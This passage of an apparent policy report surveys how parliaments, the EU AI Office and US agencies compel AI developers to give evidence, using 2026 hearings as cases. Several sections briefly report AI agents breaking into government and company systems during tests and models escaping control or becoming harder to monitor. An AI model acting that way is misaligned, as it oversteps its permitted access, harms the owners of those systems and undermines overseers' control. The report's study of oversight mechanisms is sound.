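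The courts offer only partial protection against abuse. Under *Barenblatt*, judges may not examine motives, and under *Eastland*, most challenges cannot be heard in court until the witness has refused. The First Amendment sets some limits. In 1963 the Supreme Court reversed the contempt conviction of a civil rights leader who would not use his group's membership list to answer a Florida legislative committee. The Court required the state to show a substantial connection between the information and a compelling public interest. A similar argument might protect a list of an AI company's users, or perhaps its discussions of which political opinions a chatbot should express. The argument would be much weaker for the results of a hacking test or the log of a break-in.

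Partisanship also varies from case to case. Democrats and Republicans voted together against Backpage and Black, and senators of both parties summoned the social media executives. Bipartisan backing helps with enforcement as well as reputation, because the witness has no reason to expect that the next election will end the matter. With AI developers in 2027, the more likely difficulty is a subpoena backed by only one party, which a company can contest for months at little risk while the Justice Department declines to act.

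## How other parliaments and international committees summon executives

Most parliaments can order people to give evidence, and a few threaten heavier penalties than the US Congress does, but they seldom impose them. A committee that wants to question an executive normally sends an invitation, negotiates the date and accepts whomever the company offers. The committee has even less choice if the executive lives abroad, because its orders generally have no force outside its own country.

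| Body | Heaviest penalty for refusing to testify | Record |
|---|---|---|
| UK House of Commons | Imprisonment by the House | Nobody imprisoned since 1880 |
| Canadian House of Commons | Imprisonment by the House | Nobody imprisoned since 1913; a public rebuke in 2024 |
| Australian Parliament | Six months in prison, or a fine of A$5,000 for a person and A$25,000 for a company | Nobody imprisoned since 1955 |
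| South Korean National Assembly | Three years in prison or a fine of up to 30 million won, imposed by a court | Courts have fined several executives |
| European Parliament | Loss of lobbying passes | Monsanto in 2017 and Amazon in 2024 |

### Britain

In the House of Commons, select committees are cross-party groups of MPs that examine the work of government departments. The House gives them the power to "send for persons, papers and records". If a witness declines an invitation, the committee can issue a formal summons, which an official of the House delivers. If the witness still refuses, the committee can only report this to the full House, which decides whether the refusal is a contempt.

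A summons can be enough to make someone attend if they are in the country and have a reputation to protect. In July 2011 the culture committee wanted to question Rupert Murdoch and his son James about phone hacking at one of their newspapers, but neither would come on the date it proposed. The committee summoned them, and both appeared five days later.

The threat of publicity didn't sway Dominic Cummings, who had directed the official campaign for Britain to leave the European Union. In 2018 he refused to appear before the same committee's inquiry into disinformation, and then defied an order from the whole House. The House formally admonished him for contempt in April 2019, and less than four months later he became the prime minister's chief adviser.

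The Commons has never renounced its power to imprison, and it last imposed a fine in 1666. Reviving either penalty would invite a court challenge, since MPs would be judging a complaint brought by their own colleagues. In 1991 the European Court of Human Rights ruled against Malta because its parliament had tried a magazine editor for contempt in a similar way.

In May 2021 the Commons Committee of Privileges, which investigates contempts, proposed a draft bill that would make it a criminal offence to defy a committee's summons without a reasonable excuse. The ordinary courts would give the accused a fair trial, and witnesses would have a penalty to fear. But to decide whether an excuse was reasonable, a court might also have to examine how the summoning committee had behaved, and British judges have stayed out of Parliament's proceedings for more than three centuries. The Committee of Privileges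 consulted on the idea and repeated its call for legislation in June 2022, but no government has brought the bill forward.

The offence would have had little effect on an executive who stayed in California, but it could have mattered for Google DeepMind, which is headquartered in London.

### Canada and Australia

Canada's House of Commons inherited the British powers and has used them more recently. In 1913 it jailed a businessman, R. C. Miller, for about four months for refusing to answer a committee's questions about payments connected to government contracts. In April 2024 it called Kristian Firth to the bar of the House, the brass rail that marks the entrance to the chamber. His small company had won contracts for the government's border app, and he had avoided a committee's questions about them. The Speaker rebuked him, and MPs then questioned him in front of the whole chamber. The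 questioning was humiliating and produced some answers, but Firth lived in Canada and had little means of escaping it.

Australia set its penalties in a statute, the Parliamentary Privileges Act 1987. Under section 4, conduct is a contempt only if it improperly interferes with the work of a chamber or committee, or is intended or likely to do so. Section 7 sets the maximum penalties shown in the table above. If a chamber sends someone to prison, its warrant must describe the offence, and a court can decide whether the conduct could amount to an offence. The Act therefore protects witnesses more than British law does and gives the chamber a clearer basis for acting.

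Even so, Australian committees use the Act mainly as a warning. In April 2024 Brad Banducci, the chief executive of the supermarket chain Woolworths, repeatedly avoided a question from Senator Nick McKim about the company's return on equity, a measure of profit. McKim reminded him that he could go to prison for six months, but nobody took the matter further. The fine for a company is too small to influence a frontier developer's decisions, so the threat to an individual matters more, but only if that person is in Australia.

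### Facebook in Delhi and Coupang in Seoul

Companies have also disputed whether a legislature had the authority to inquire. The leading Indian case is *Ajit Mohan v. Legislative Assembly of Delhi* (2021). After riots killed 53 people in Delhi in February 2020, the city's assembly set up a committee on peace and harmony, which wanted to know whether Facebook had allowed posts that incited violence. In September the committee summoned Ajit Mohan, the head of Facebook's Indian business. The company declined on his behalf, and the committee threatened him in a second notice with proceedings for breach of privilege.

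Mohan and Facebook went to the Supreme Court. They argued that online platforms and policing were subjects for the national parliament, that the assembly could not compel an outsider who had no part in its work, and that Mohan had a right to stay silent. While the case was pending, the committee withdrew its notices and sent a milder notice to the company.

The court ruled in July 2021 that the challenge was premature and that an assembly can summon people who are not its members. It also held that the assembly's inquiry could go beyond making laws, because a legislature has other functions. But the national government controls policing and public order in Delhi, so the court said Facebook's representative could refuse questions on those subjects without being in contempt. It also criticised the committee's chair for announcing, before hearing from the company, that Facebook should be a co-accused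 in the riots.

Facebook sent Shivnath Thukral, its public policy director in India, to the assembly in November 2021. He did not have to answer questions about law and order, which the assembly did not control, and he declined some for that reason. An AI developer could make the same argument wherever one level of government controls the subject and another holds the hearing.

South Korea's law is stricter. Under its Act on Testimony and Appraisal before the National Assembly, a witness who stays away without good reason faces up to three years in prison or a fine of between 10 million and 30 million won. During formal audits and investigations, a committee can also order officials to bring an absent witness to the hearing. The Assembly cannot impose either penalty itself, so it files a criminal complaint, and prosecutors and a court take over.

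South Korean courts have treated absence as a minor offence. In 2013 a court fined the billionaire Chung Yong-jin, who ran the Shinsegae retail group, for missing parliamentary sessions while he was travelling abroad. The fine was 15 million won (about $13,000 at the time), which is unlikely to deter someone that wealthy.

Bom Kim, the founder of the online retailer Coupang, tested the law again in December 2025. His company had disclosed a leak of data from about 33.7 million customer accounts, more than half the country's population. The Assembly's science and technology committee summoned Kim, a US citizen, to a hearing on 17 December. He declined, citing his duties as head of a global company. Coupang instead sent Harold Rogers, the American interim head of its Korean business, who answered through an interpreter while lawmakers complained that he was avoiding their questions. Kim missed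 further hearings on 30 and 31 December, and the committee voted to file a criminal complaint against him. Unlike British MPs, the committee had a clear offence with real penalties and prosecutors to pursue it, but it still could not get Kim to attend.

### The International Grand Committee

Between 2018 and 2019 several parliaments jointly tried to pressure Facebook's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg. In March 2018 newspapers reported that the consultancy Cambridge Analytica had obtained data on tens of millions of Facebook users. The British culture committee, which was already investigating disinformation, asked Zuckerberg to testify. He had agreed to appear before the US Congress, but he sent the British committee his chief technology officer, Mike Schroepfer, who did not fully answer about 40 of its questions. The committee's chair, Damian Collins, wrote that MPs would formally summon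 Zuckerberg the next time he entered the country.

Collins and Bob Zimmer, who chaired the Canadian House of Commons committee on privacy, then invited members of other parliaments to form an International Grand Committee. They asked Zuckerberg to appear before it in London, but Facebook declined again.

Twenty-four parliamentarians from Argentina, Belgium, Brazil, Canada, France, Ireland, Latvia, Singapore and the United Kingdom met in a Westminster committee room on 27 November 2018. An empty chair stood behind a card with the name of Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's chief executive. Richard Allan, a Facebook vice-president and member of the House of Lords, sat next to it and conceded that Zuckerberg's absence did not look good.

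The Grand Committee had a signed set of principles, but no treaty or statute had created it and it had no legal powers of its own. Its London session was formally a meeting of the British culture committee with foreign members as guests, so any order to a witness had to come from the British side. The same arrangement applied in Ottawa the following year. Having ten parliaments involved could make a refusal more embarrassing, but it did not give the summons more legal force.

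### The Six4Three papers

A few days before the London hearing, the British committee had used its own power on someone it could reach. Six4Three, a small American company whose app found photographs of Facebook friends in swimwear, had sued Facebook in California in 2015 for cutting off the data the app needed. Through the lawsuit, Six4Three's lawyers obtained thousands of pages of internal Facebook documents, which a judge had ordered them to keep secret.

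Collins learned that Ted Kramer, the company's founder, was visiting London. The committee ordered Kramer to produce the papers, and an official went to his hotel with a final warning. Kramer went to Parliament, where he was told he risked a fine or imprisonment. He later told the California court he had panicked and copied files from his laptop onto a memory stick. The judge called what had happened "unconscionable".

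The committee published about 250 pages on 5 December 2018. The pages showed that Facebook had let selected companies, including Airbnb, Lyft and Netflix, keep special access to data after restricting access for others. In a 2013 exchange, Zuckerberg approved a plan to cut off Vine, a video app owned by a competitor. Facebook had revealed little of this in its public statements.

Facebook objected that Six4Three had chosen the documents to suit its lawsuit, and the committee did get one point wrong. At the London hearing, Collins cited a 2014 email in which an engineer warned that Russian internet addresses were drawing huge amounts of data from the platform. The email was genuine, but the committee didn't have the rest of the conversation. Facebook then released later emails showing that its engineers had investigated and found no sign of Russian activity.

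Another committee probably could not repeat the episode on purpose. It depended on a litigant who had already obtained the documents through a lawsuit, carried them on his laptop and took a business trip at the right moment. The penalty that frightened Kramer had also been out of use for more than a century, and someone with a British lawyer might have refused to comply. The method also forced him to choose between defying a parliament and defying a judge at home. Even so, the committee obtained more from a minor opponent of Facebook than from months of letters to the company.

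### Ottawa and the open summons

The Canadian privacy committee went further than the British had with Zuckerberg himself. After inviting him several times, it voted unanimously on 9 May 2019 to summon him and Sheryl Sandberg, Facebook's chief operating officer, to a second meeting of the Grand Committee in Ottawa. Zimmer sent the summons to both executives and to Facebook Canada, according to the Standing Committee on Access to Information, Privacy and Ethics' *Committee Summons Facebook's Mark Zuckerberg and Sheryl Sandberg to Appear* (2019).

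Neither executive attended the hearing on 28 May, where their name cards stood in front of two empty chairs. Kevin Chan and Neil Potts answered for Facebook. The committee (ETHI) lists both as global policy directors in its *Minutes of Proceedings* (2019). Zimmer complained that Potts did not appear in a list of Facebook's hundred most important executives, according to CJR's *Canada hits Zuckerberg with summons for failing to appear* (2019). Google and Twitter also sent policy staff.

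The Canadian members then passed a motion by Charlie Angus, a vice-chair of the committee. It directed Zimmer to serve Zuckerberg, Sandberg or both with a formal summons if they arrived in Canada "for any purpose". If the House was not sitting, Zimmer was to call a special meeting to hear them. The motion depended on their arrival because the committee could do little to either executive while they were outside Canada.

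CJR attributed the open summons to the Canadian government, but it came from a parliamentary committee. CJR also wrote that Canada had already served Zuckerberg with a summons in 2018, while the committee's own account mentions only invitations. CJR was correct that a contempt finding would have needed a vote of the House and would have been mostly a formality, because jail was so unlikely.

In its June 2019 report, the Standing Committee on Access to Information, Privacy and Ethics (2019) asked its successors in the next Parliament to keep pursuing Zuckerberg's appearance. Parliament dissolved that September for an election, which ended the committee's work and its orders, including the summons. Nobody is known to have served it on either executive before then. Its only effect on Zuckerberg was that a trip to Canada might have been awkward for a few months.

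Besides Canada, ten countries took part in Ottawa: Costa Rica, Ecuador, Estonia, Germany, Ireland, Mexico, Morocco, Saint Lucia, Singapore and the United Kingdom. Only the British, Canadian, Irish and Singaporean parliaments had members at both the London and Ottawa meetings. The group could attract attention, but because its membership changed, it could not easily follow up an evasive answer from one meeting to the next. The Grand Committee met in Dublin in November 2019, again without Zuckerberg. It later renamed itself the International Grand Committee on Disinformation and turned mainly to online discussions among legislators and experts.

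### The European Parliament

The European Parliament makes laws that bind every frontier developer doing business in the European Union, but it has weaker investigative powers than most of the EU's national parliaments. Under Article 226 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, it can set up a temporary committee of inquiry to examine alleged breaches of EU law or failures in applying it. Rules from 1995 let such a committee ask EU institutions and national governments to send officials. It can invite anyone else to testify, but private witnesses may decline.

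The European Parliament cannot strengthen its powers of inquiry alone. The treaty requires the consent of the Council, where national governments sit, and of the European Commission, and an inquiry would usually investigate these same bodies. Parliament proposed stronger powers in 2012, including penalties for witnesses who refused to appear, but the other two institutions have not agreed.

Companies also appear voluntarily, on terms that suit them. Mark Zuckerberg met the leaders of the European Parliament's political groups in Brussels in May 2018, a few weeks after he testified in Washington. They asked all their questions first, and he used the remaining time to answer the ones he chose. In 2022 the Israeli spyware maker NSO sent its general counsel to one of the Parliament's committees of inquiry, where he would not discuss particular customers.

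The European Parliament can withdraw the long-term passes that give a company's lobbyists access to its buildings if the company refuses a formal summons to a committee hearing without a good reason. Losing the passes is the only penalty, so the summons is not binding in the usual sense. Parliament first used this sanction in 2017 against the chemicals company Monsanto, which had declined to attend a hearing on the weedkiller glyphosate.

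The next case involved Amazon, which declined to attend a January 2024 hearing where the employment committee wanted to question it about working conditions in its warehouses. Planned visits by members to its sites had also fallen through. In February, Parliament withdrew the passes of 14 Amazon lobbyists. Amazon said it was disappointed and wanted to keep talking to lawmakers. Its staff could still meet members elsewhere or enter the buildings as a member's guests.

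Losing its passes to Parliament probably hurts a company most while Parliament is writing a law that affects it, for example when a developer is lobbying over changes to the EU's AI rules. But that loss would be hard to compare with the risk of disclosing a damaging test result, and it would hardly affect a developer with few lobbyists in Brussels.

### The Australian hearings of 2026

Two Australian committees were investigating AI when news of the Medicare intrusion broke on 24 September. A Senate inquiry led by the Greens was examining how AI and data centres affect communities, industries, water and energy. *From patchwork to playbook* (Webb, Newcomb and colleagues, 2026) records that both chambers created the other, the Joint Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence, on 20 August. The committee's subjects ranged from jobs and copyright to national security, and it had to report by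 30 November.

The Senate inquiry had only asked Sam Altman and Dario Amodei to appear, as Stan reported in *Australian inquiry asks Altman and Amodei to testify* (2026). Reuters used the stronger verb "called" in its headline, *OpenAI, Anthropic CEOs called to appear at Australian AI probe* (2026), but the article refers to "written requests". Senator Sarah Hanson-Young, who chairs the inquiry, said the two men "must front up", but no legal order backed this political demand.

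The invitations to Anthropic and OpenAI went out late in the week before the Australian Senate hearing on Thursday 1 October. Both companies said they would not send their chief executives because of the short notice, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic, OpenAI will not attend Australian senate AI hearing on October 1* (2026). Anthropic asked for another date, and OpenAI said it would stay in touch about further hearings. The excuse was reasonable, since the chief executives would have had less than a week to arrange a trip across the Pacific. A committee that wanted to test whether Altman would ever come should have offered him several dates.

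OpenAI did send Jason Kwon, its chief strategy officer, from the United States to the joint committee's hearing in Sydney on 6 October. That committee had asked for less than Hanson-Young's and, as Stan noted, had not requested either chief executive. Its chair, Jo Briskey, was also a member of the governing party, while Hanson-Young's party sits outside the government. Anthropic said it would send executives from the US and Australia but did not at first name them or say which hearing they would attend.

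Anthropic, Google and Microsoft also sent representatives to Sydney. According to The Queenslander's *AI giants fly in as safety, copyright debates heat up* (2026), Anthropic said in its submission that the industry needed to slow the pace at which AI capabilities improve, and called on governments to impose safety obligations. It also asked for exemptions from copyright law so it could train models in Australia. Google argued that existing laws already covered AI and that Australia would isolate itself by writing its own rules.

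Kwon repeated OpenAI's apology. According to Xinhua's *Australian inquiry calls for independent safety checks of AI companies* (2026), he said the company had added monitoring that lets staff stop a training run if a model reaches the internet when it shouldn't, and that it would support a legal duty to report similar incidents. These commitments were useful, and the second made it harder for OpenAI to oppose such a law later. But they concerned the future, and the committee still had none of OpenAI's internal messages about the delay. There was also more than one incident to ask about, since Reuters reported that the company's agents had breached at least four Australian government websites, including the Medicare portal.

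The joint committee sent its early advice to the prime minister in a letter on 12 October. It recommended placing independent experts inside leading AI companies to report safety findings and incidents. It also wanted companies to show security agencies new models early as a condition of training them in Australia, and a continuing parliamentary inquiry to monitor AI after the committee had finished. The next day, The Queenslander's *'Political' concerns after AI inquiry's letter vetted* (2026) reported an accusation that the government had vetted the letter, and one senator's worry about interference. If it did, the letter is weaker evidence of what the committee thought, though vetting seems more likely to have softened the advice than to have added demands.

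The final report appeared in November, ahead of the deadline. It made more than 40 recommendations, including the creation of a new safety regulator, according to Dynamic Business' *Parliament wants Australia to go its own way on AI*. The committee supported building data centres and training frontier models in Australia, but with conditions on the companies training the models, according to Telecompaper's *Australian AI committee backs data centre investment and local compute*.

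Those conditions may give Australia more influence than a summons would. Anthropic has said it wants to train models in the country, and a government can require disclosure in return for permission. But the conditions wouldn't bind a developer that trains elsewhere, even if one of its agents breaks into an Australian website. The proposed regulator would need its own powers over such a company.

### The British hearing of 13 October

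British MPs also began with letters. On 22 September, the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee announced in *Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic invited to appear before Business Committee* (2026) that it had invited the four companies to a session on AI security three weeks later. The headline of Koopman's *OpenAI and Anthropic summoned to parliament as AI fears grow* (2026) used the word "summoned" for this invitation. All four companies accepted, so the committee never had to decide whether to issue a formal summons.

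The committee's announcement did not ask for witnesses of a particular rank, and the companies mostly sent people whose job is dealing with governments. *AI adoption, safety and governance* (2026) lists as witnesses Anthropic's and OpenAI's heads of policy for Europe, the Middle East and Africa, Meta's vice-president for global policy and a senior director from Google DeepMind. Anthropic's witness, Lord Booth-Smith, sits in the House of Lords, as Richard Allan of Facebook did in 2018. A Commons committee cannot summon a member of the Lords, so if Lord Booth-Smith had declined, the MPs would have had to ask Anthropic for someone else.

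Before the companies spoke, the committee heard from researchers who had worked at frontier developers. One of them, formerly at OpenAI, told MPs that an Anthropic employee thought there was a five per cent chance of AI plotting against humanity (Koopman, 2026, *AI firms taking 'catastrophically high' risks, ex-OpenAI researcher warns MPs*). This was a secondhand report of an opinion, but it gave MPs something specific to raise. The committee put the former employees' evidence to the company witnesses directly afterwards, which is good practice because a policy executive finds it harder to give a prepared answer when someone has just contradicted it.

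In the questions it announced in advance, the committee asked mainly for views. It asked whether the law should require safety testing before a model's release or let companies decide when a model needs it. It also asked whether companies would accept mandatory reporting of serious incidents, including deceptive behaviour and signs that human control was failing, and what would prevent competition from driving safety standards down. A head of policy can answer all of these without knowing what happened in any particular test. The committee did not include a question about who had approved OpenAI's July experiment, or about which unreleased models a company was using internally.

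After the session, the committee's chair, Liam Byrne, said that MPs had heard "disarray among the tech giants" over the rules needed to keep people safe. He added in *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks* (2026) that senior officials had admitted the government had not decided how or when it would act. Byrne complained that the companies had failed to agree on rules, but he did not attribute positions to individual companies, accuse any witness of withholding facts, or threaten to recall one under summons.

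Five weeks after the hearing, the committee published *Guardrails for growth* (2026), which identifies ten gaps in Britain's arrangements for AI safety. The gaps include no legal power to examine models, no independent checks on companies' safety claims and no duty to report incidents. The committee also noted that most firms building the most advanced models have their headquarters in the United States and China, beyond British jurisdiction.

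None of the ten gaps concerns Parliament's own power to obtain evidence. MPs may have thought this sensible, since a regulator with technical staff could do more with a developer's logs than a committee could. But a regulator needs legislation, and until it exists the committee has only the powers that Cummings defied. It could still use them more firmly than it has. It could summon Google DeepMind's managers in London, as well as the British staff of the other three companies, who may hold relevant documents. The science committee addressed its September questions about the Hugging Face break-in to the minister for AI, not to OpenAI.

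### No grand committee for AI

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google appeared before the Australian committee on 6 October and the British one on 13 October. Both committees asked about incident reporting and safety rules, and both had to rely on what the companies chose to tell them. A joint hearing, or even a shared list of questions, would have let them compare the answers and notice if a company supported a rule in one country and resisted it in the other.

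No body like the International Grand Committee appears to exist for AI. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development runs a parliamentary group on AI in which legislators exchange ideas, and the Inter-Parliamentary Union has passed a resolution on the subject. Neither calls companies to account for particular incidents. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee is taking evidence on how Britain could secure a global convention on AI safety during its 2027 G20 presidency, but the convention would be an agreement between governments.

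Reviving the Grand Committee would be easy, since it needs only willing chairs and a host. The host should be a legislature that can summon the relevant executives. If the committee met in London, a parliamentary committee could at least summon people from Google DeepMind. Washington would be better, because a congressional committee could subpoena OpenAI and Anthropic, which are based in the United States, if its chair were willing to let foreign legislators help with the questions.

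## How regulators and attorneys general demand information

A regulator can demand information without waiting for a hearing or a vote in a legislature. It has permanent staff and powers listed in a statute, but it can use those powers only on the subjects the statute covers. Since 2 August 2026, a European Union law written for AI models has let the European Commission, the EU's executive, order developers to answer questions and open their models to testing. The United States has no federal equivalent. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) and the state attorneys general mostly rely on consumer protection laws written for ordinary businesses.

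### The European Union's four powers

The EU's AI Act requires any developer that offers a general-purpose model in the EU, wherever the developer is based, to document how it built the model. If a model carries "systemic risk", the Act's term for a risk of large-scale harm, its developer must also test it, reduce the risks, keep it secure and report serious incidents. The Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10^25 computing operations carries systemic risk. The Commission enforces these duties through its AI Office.

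The European Commission's mildest formal power is the request for information. According to the Commission's *Article 91*, which gives the Act's text as of 27 July 2026, the Commission can request a developer's documentation and anything else it needs to judge whether the developer is complying. That seems broad enough to cover incident logs and internal emails. The request must state its legal basis, purpose and deadline, and the fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers. A developer may reply through its lawyers but remains responsible for what they say. The duty to answer falls on the company, and Articles 91 to 93 don't let the Commission question an engineer under oath or search an office.

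Article 92 lets the AI Office evaluate a model, but it must first consult the AI Board, which represents the member states. The office can do this only if the information it gathered under Article 91 was not enough to assess compliance, or if it is investigating a systemic risk across the EU, for example after an alert from the Act's scientific panel of independent experts. The Commission can then require access to the model through an API, the interface that customers' software uses to reach it, or by other technical means, including the source code.

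The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), adopted on 20 July, allows that access to cover the model's weights (the numbers that training produces), the servers that run it and every level of access the developer gives its own employees. That should let testers examine a model with its safeguards reduced, as OpenAI did in July. The Commission can also make the developer switch off any logging that would show what the testers did. If the Commission appoints outside experts, it must check them for shared ownership and recent contracts with developers. A developer can object that an expert is not independent, but cannot veto the appointment.

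Under Article 93, the Commission can request that a developer comply with its duties, reduce a risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall a model. It can require a developer to reduce a systemic risk only after an evaluation has raised a serious and substantiated concern. Before requesting any measure, the AI Office may hold a "structured dialogue" with the company. If the company offers commitments during that dialogue to reduce a systemic risk, the Commission can make them binding and close the matter.

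In urgent cases, the July regulation lets the Commission issue temporary orders before it opens formal proceedings, including an order to keep a model off the market. It can do this if there is a risk of serious damage and an initial finding that the developer broke the Act. Such an order would do little about a model the developer never meant to sell, like OpenAI's July prototype.

### What a fine could amount to

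Article 101 of the EU AI Act lets the Commission fine a developer for breaking the Act, ignoring a request for information, giving misleading answers, refusing access to a model or failing to carry out a requested measure. The maximum is 3% of worldwide turnover in the preceding financial year or €15 million, whichever is higher. The percentage applies to any company with turnover above €500 million.

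If a developer earns €10 billion in 2026 and the Commission fines it in 2027 for refusing access to a model, the fine could be at most €300 million, or about eleven days' revenue. If the company's revenue doubled in 2027, it would earn that amount in less than six days. The actual fine would probably be lower, because the Commission has to consider the nature, gravity and duration of the offence. A developer with a very damaging secret might prefer to pay, but the Commission could still restrict the model in the EU, and losing that market could cost much more than the fine.

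The process also takes time. The Commission must send the developer its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a reply of up to 50 pages, excluding annexes. It must then give the developer access to its file on request, and the EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase any fine. The Commission has five years from the offence to impose a fine. Each formal step in an investigation restarts that period, but the total cannot exceed ten years, excluding time spent in court. Article 101 mentions "periodic penalty payments" but does not specify their rate or when they apply. A developer that refuses access might therefore not face a penalty that grows each day, as someone in contempt of a US court can.

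### The first requests to developers

All four powers have applied since 2 August 2026. Developers' duties began a year earlier, although developers have until August 2027 to bring models released before August 2025 into compliance. The Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments, postponed the Act's rules for high-risk uses of AI, such as in hiring, to December 2027 and August 2028, but did not change the powers over general-purpose models. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* noted during negotiations over the package that the proposed delay did not directly affect Articles 91 to 93, and the Commission's updated text marks no changes in those articles or in Article 101.

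Before August, the EU relied on developers to give it access to their models voluntarily. OpenAI offered the Commission access to a new model, but Anthropic had not offered access to Claude Mythos, a model with strong hacking abilities. Anthropic also declined to meet members of the European Parliament about Mythos, citing short notice. The IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, reported a Commission spokesman as saying that the Commission would secure access to Mythos if needed once its new powers applied.

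The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. The requests went to more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia, according to Borak's *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (2026). Most of the requests concerned copyright. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reports that the office also asked some developers of the most advanced models how they prevent people or AI from stealing a model, how much access they give outside testers and how they monitor models after release.

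The AI Office titled the document "Simple request for information". In EU competition law, a company can be fined for answering a simple request falsely, but not for ignoring it. The AI Act doesn't make that distinction. Under Article 91 the developer "shall supply" the information, and Article 101 allows a fine for failing to. But Euractiv reports that if a company didn't reply, the Commission would first send a second request, and the company would risk a fine only after that.

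Inside IT's *EU will von OpenAI und Anthropic Klarheit über KI-Risiken* (2026) reported that Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, confirmed in October that OpenAI, Anthropic and several Chinese companies were among the recipients. Both OpenAI and Anthropic had reported break-ins that summer. Anthropic said in July that its models had got into the systems of three companies during cybersecurity tests. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the Commission was investigating both developers. The two had already voluntarily handed over documents that the AI Office judged insufficient, according to Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026), which relayed the Euronews report without confirming it.

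A second round of questions followed in November. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) relays a report that the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic how many incidents had happened, where they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed as a result. It also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor. Three months after its first requests, the Commission was still trying to establish how many incidents there had been.

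European Commission officials said on 31 July that both developers had told them about the incidents privately before they became public, according to a Reuters report carried by Euronext. Brando Benifei, who helped steer the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the Hugging Face break-in from a company's blog post, according to *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026). The officials were better placed to know, though Parliament may well have found out from the blog post.

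As far as is publicly known, the Commission has not yet evaluated a model, requested a measure or fined anyone under these powers. In September its spokesman Thomas Regnier told journalists that it could restrict, withdraw or even recall models "in extreme cases" (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). According to the European Commission, the scientific panel held a special meeting on 9 October about models that had escaped control. An alert from the panel could lead to an evaluation. An open letter described in Uuk's newsletter urged EU leaders to follow the requests with evaluations, market removal and fines. On its help page, the Commission describes informal "technical compliance dialogues" as its first choice and reserves formal powers for cases where they fall short.

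Caution may also reflect legal doubt. Lawyers quoted by Constantin say the Act's research exemption puts testing out of the Commission's reach. The Act does not cover research, testing or development of a model before its release. The exemption excludes testing in real-world conditions, but the Act defines that as a planned trial of a system for its intended purpose, which hardly describes an agent breaking out of a test. The exemption would best protect OpenAI's unreleased prototype. It would be a weaker defence for a model already on sale, because the developer must keep assessing the model's risks and the Commission could reasonably say it needs to know about a break-in to judge those assessments. Nobody has yet put the question to a court.

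The AI Office is also small. Agence Europe reported before the powers took effect that 40 of the office's 140 staff worked on AI safety. According to Lawfare, the think tank Pour Demain has recommended having at least 160 people by 2030 just to supervise general-purpose models. Testing a frontier model with employee-level access requires specialists whom the developers also want to hire. The office can appoint outside experts, but this only partly solves the problem because many of the best ones have recently worked for a developer.

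### The Federal Trade Commission

The FTC enforces a federal ban on unfair or deceptive business practices. It can investigate whether a developer misled customers about safety, or whether the developer's product injured them. It has no general authority over dangerous AI, so it would have trouble investigating an internal hacking test unless the test harmed consumers or contradicted something the company had told them.

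The FTC's main tool in an investigation is the civil investigative demand, a binding order for documents, data, written answers or sworn testimony. Once the commissioners have voted to authorise demands on a subject, a single commissioner can sign each one. In November 2023 they authorised demands about AI products and services for ten years. A company can petition the FTC to cancel or narrow a demand. If the company still refuses, the FTC has to ask a federal court to order compliance, as it cannot fine the company itself.

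In July 2023 the *Washington Post* published a 20-page demand for information that the FTC had sent to OpenAI. The FTC wanted to know whether OpenAI had harmed people through false statements that ChatGPT made about them, and whether poor security had exposed users' data. It also asked how OpenAI assessed risks before releasing a model, and for a list of occasions when the company had held one back because of safety concerns. An investigator looking into a frontier developer today would want similar information.

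The public has never seen OpenAI's answers. More than three years after the FTC's demand, the agency does not appear to have announced a complaint, a settlement or the end of the investigation. The demand may have changed OpenAI's conduct, since having to describe a safety process to a regulator gives a company a reason to have one. But the FTC keeps material from investigations confidential, and outsiders know about this demand only because someone leaked it.

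The FTC's second tool, Section 6(b) of the FTC Act, is meant for studying an industry. It lets the agency order companies to file special reports about their business and practices, even when it does not suspect them of breaking the law. The FTC usually sends these orders to fewer than ten companies, because collecting the same information from ten or more requires approval from the White House budget office. A company that has not filed within 30 days of being notified of its failure can owe a penalty, but only a few hundred dollars a day. As with a civil investigative demand, the FTC would need a court order to force a company to comply.

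On 11 September 2025 the FTC sent such orders to seven companies whose chatbots people may treat as companions: Alphabet, Character Technologies, Instagram, Meta, OpenAI, Snap and xAI. The agency asked how they measured and tested harm to children and teenagers, how they made money from users' attention, and what they told parents about the risks. The orders followed reports of teenagers who had killed themselves after long conversations with chatbots.

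The FTC does not appear to have published a report from that study. For an earlier study of partnerships between AI developers and cloud companies, it sent orders to Alphabet, Amazon, Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI in January 2024, and its staff published a report just under a year later. A study of social media and video streaming companies took almost four years, from December 2020 to September 2024. The AI partnerships report described contract terms that the companies had kept private, such as how much of an investment a developer had to spend on its investor's cloud services. Such details help a legislature write rules, but studies this slow would not help anyone decide whether to delay a model due out next month.

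If a company challenges a demand in court, the judge will normally apply a test from *United States v. Morton Salt* (1950). The FTC had ordered a group of salt producers to stop fixing prices, and later demanded reports showing how they had complied. The Supreme Court upheld the demand and said that a court should enforce one if it meets three conditions:

- The inquiry is within the agency's authority.
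- The demand is not too indefinite.
- The information is reasonably relevant to the inquiry.

The agency does not have to show that anyone probably broke the law. The Court wrote that even "official curiosity" could be enough, because law enforcers may check that companies are obeying the law. Later courts have also refused demands that would seriously disrupt a business or that an agency issued in bad faith, but companies rarely win on either ground. An AI developer would do best to challenge the agency's authority, for example by arguing that a consumer protection agency may not ask about a test that involved no consumers.

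### State attorneys general

Every state has a consumer protection law, and most let the attorney general issue civil investigative demands before filing a lawsuit. In August 2025, for example, Texas Attorney General Ken Paxton issued demands to Meta and Character.AI to find out whether they had misled children by presenting chatbots as sources of mental health support. State courts usually judge such demands by a test close to the one in *Morton Salt*.

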